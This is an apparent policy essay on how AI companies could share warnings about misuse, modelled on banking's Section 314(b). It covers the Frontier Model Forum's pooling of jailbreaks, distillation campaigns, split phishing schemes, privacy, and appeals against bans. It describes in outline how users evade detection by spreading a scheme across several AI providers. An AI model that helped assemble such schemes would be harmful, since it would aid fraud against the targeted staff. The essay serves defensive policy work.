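The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026), members have shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The forum hopes to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next.

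It gives no figures for how many warnings members have sent or what resulted from them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, had already called the details of implementation and use unclear. The most specific public account is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported in April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the forum to share information about distillation.

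The American government has planned a second channel, an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Companies in many industries already use ISACs to warn one another about security threats. The White House called for the AI centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described its progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, would rather use existing centres, according to its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. That would probably be quicker, since they already have members and procedures.

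It is unclear who in government would lead. In January 2025, CISA issued a playbook to guide companies, agencies and foreign partners in voluntarily sharing information about security incidents involving AI systems (CISA, 2025). In August, a report proposed that CISA take charge of protecting the AI industry, according to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Yet the White House left CISA out of its new AI task force, which experts thought could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

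California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties concern serious incidents, so a company that merely suspects a user of collecting the parts of a phishing kit wouldn't normally have to report it. On November 12, 2026, the White House task force discussed national reporting standards for AI developers but had adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

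The forum wants to keep reporting separate from sharing, and its presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advises governments not to design sharing systems that accidentally trigger a duty to report. This happens in banking, where a question from another bank can oblige the recipient to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which discourages banks from taking part in sharing.

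### Section 314(b), part by part

The AI industry has a rough version of some parts of Section 314(b) and nothing at all for others.

| Part of Section 314(b) | Nearest AI counterpart | What could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible members: institutions with an anti-money-laundering programme | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | A law that admits any provider with a programme for detecting misuse |
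| Registration: yearly notice to FinCEN | Signing the forum's agreement | A list of participants that any of them can check |
| Permitted purpose: laundering, terrorism and account decisions | The forum's three categories | A list of serious crimes that users commit with AI |
| Liability shield | A 2015 law on cyber threats, about to expire | Congress |
| Secrecy | The forum's confidentiality rules | Contracts, with exceptions for appeals |
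| Central recipient: FinCEN, through SARs | None for most crimes | The proposed AI centre or an existing one |
| Feedback: very little | None published | A required reply to each warning |

**Membership and registration.** The forum's members run many of the most widely used models, but the distillation campaigns also ran through cloud platforms and services that resell access. Without those companies, the pool would lack records from the places where accounts are hardest to trace. Registration is the easiest part to copy, because the forum could publish a list of registered companies right away. A yearly renewal would remove companies that had stopped protecting the records they received.

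**Purpose.** The forum's three categories suit threats to the models themselves and very large dangers. A thief who asks an agent for a payroll notice has not broken into a model or gained a dangerous new capability, so the scheme may fall outside all three. Most split schemes would probably be ordinary crimes like this. Banks had a similar problem with fraud until a FinCEN fact sheet settled most of their doubts in June 2026. AI companies have no regulator that could issue one, so the forum's members would have to widen the agreement themselves.

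The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers the closest legal protection for companies that pool records. It lets companies share signs of cyberattacks with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. It would probably cover an internet address that a thief used to attack a company, but not a warning about someone planning an investment fraud.

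Even that protection is due to end on December 11, 2026. Industry groups want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the yearly defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Congress renews the protection a few months at a time, so a company's lawyers can hardly rely on it for a permanent programme.

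Banks are not allowed to tell customers about a suspicious activity report (SAR). AI companies have more freedom, and Anthropic has named the laboratories it accused. Contracts can protect what AI companies tell one another during an investigation, and the companies don't need to copy the banks' lasting silence towards customers.

**A central recipient.** If the thief uses four AI companies, none of them knows which of the others to ask. A central body could compare warnings from all four. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children does similar work for images of abuse, though the evidence in those cases is usually in a single file. A body that received every weak suspicion about phishing would soon have the same problem as FinCEN, with so many reports that the useful ones are hard to find. It should start with a few serious crimes and accept only warnings that include something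 another company can search for.

The AI industry could do much better than banks at giving feedback on shared records. A company that receives details of a suspicious payment method from another company can search its own records the same day and tell the sender whether it found a match and what the account had been doing. The sender could then stop using red flags that never lead to useful findings. This feedback doesn't have to wait for an investigator or a court, although a match doesn't prove a crime.

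### Why prompts are harder to pool than payments

A payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, and when it passes between banks, both record it. That is how Bank A knew to ask Bank B about the kitchen company. A prompt, however, has only one recorded party. When an agent finishes the login page, the thief downloads it, and no other AI company has a record of receiving it.

The target company may be the closest equivalent to a recipient. All four of the thief's tasks concern its staff, so its name or web address could link them. But the company's own employees also ask agents for payroll notices and login pages, and they will usually outnumber the thief.

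Prompts also have no standard fields. Magnet's list of components is one way to create them, since it reduces a long conversation to an inventory of a few ones and zeros. If several companies agreed on the list, they could combine inventories without exchanging conversations. One company might hold 1100 for the thief and another 0011, and the combined inventory would be 1111. Nobody seems to have tested this. The companies would still need a shared identifier to establish that both inventories belong to the same person, and their models might mark the same login page differently.

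Openly downloadable models are a more serious difficulty because anyone can run one on their own computer, where no company keeps a record. A drug dealer's cash sales also go unrecorded, but the dealer eventually wants the money in a bank, which can then report the deposit. Someone who makes a phishing page with a downloaded model can use it without ever going back to an AI company.

The pool would keep some value as long as hosted models are better than open (downloadable) ones. In Brown and colleagues' tests, an open model solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it could delegate work to a stronger hosted model. The hosted model's owner therefore had records of much of the work. As open models improve, users will need that help for fewer tasks, and a pool of company records will contain less of each scheme.

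### Privacy, competition and shared blacklists

Conversations can reveal far more than payments. When a customer pays a clinic, the bank knows about the payment, but an AI company may know the symptoms, the diagnosis and what the customer is afraid to tell their family. The theft of a shared database of conversations would do great harm, and governments would want access to such a database for purposes unrelated to phishing.

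The best reply is that companies rarely need to share conversations. In the distillation cases, much of the detection relied on payment methods, timing and metadata. A first warning could contain a coded payment method, a date and a category such as "phishing components". The company receiving it would discuss the user's requests with the sender only if it found a match and a person there judged it serious. Simple coding wouldn't protect data such as card numbers, because a computer can try all the possibilities, so companies would need encrypted matching of the kind banks have tried.

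This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Each company still has to search its own users' conversations to produce the warning, and a longer memory requires storing those conversations for longer. Magnet's inventory helps a little, since the company could delete a conversation and keep only the ones and zeros. But a reviewer would then have nothing to check if a user disputed the flag.

Exchanging customer information also raises competition concerns, because rivals could use the meetings to divide the market or shut out a newcomer. The forum says that its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, and the 2015 act exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust liability while the act remains in force. These assurances are harder to rely on for distillation, because the members are trying to stop their own competitors. An outside administrator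 could limit warnings to agreed categories and keep prices and product plans out of them. Each company should also decide for itself whether to ban an account, since a joint refusal to serve someone is much harder to defend than a shared warning.

Letting each company make its own decisions also helps answer the objection that sharing creates a blacklist. Suppose five companies have the same million users, and each wrongly flags a different 1,000 of them. Those 5,000 people each lose one service if companies act only on their own flags, but all five if every company copies the others' bans. An honest security researcher who lost all five might be unable to work.

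A pool can limit this harm if its members investigate after a warning but never ban an account on the warning alone. The EU's Article 75 has a similar rule for banks. IP addresses need particular care because a whole university may share one, and resellers' accounts need it too. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so some people may have been cut off without knowing they had bought access from such a service.

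Users also need a way to appeal. The company should tell a banned user what kind of activity led to the ban and whether another company's warning contributed, unless doing so would endanger someone or compromise an active investigation. A person who had no part in the first decision should review the user's explanation. If the appeal succeeds, the company should send a correction to everyone who received the warning, a step that the rules for American banks do not require. A thief would learn something from the company's reasons, but would already know from the ban that the company had noticed.
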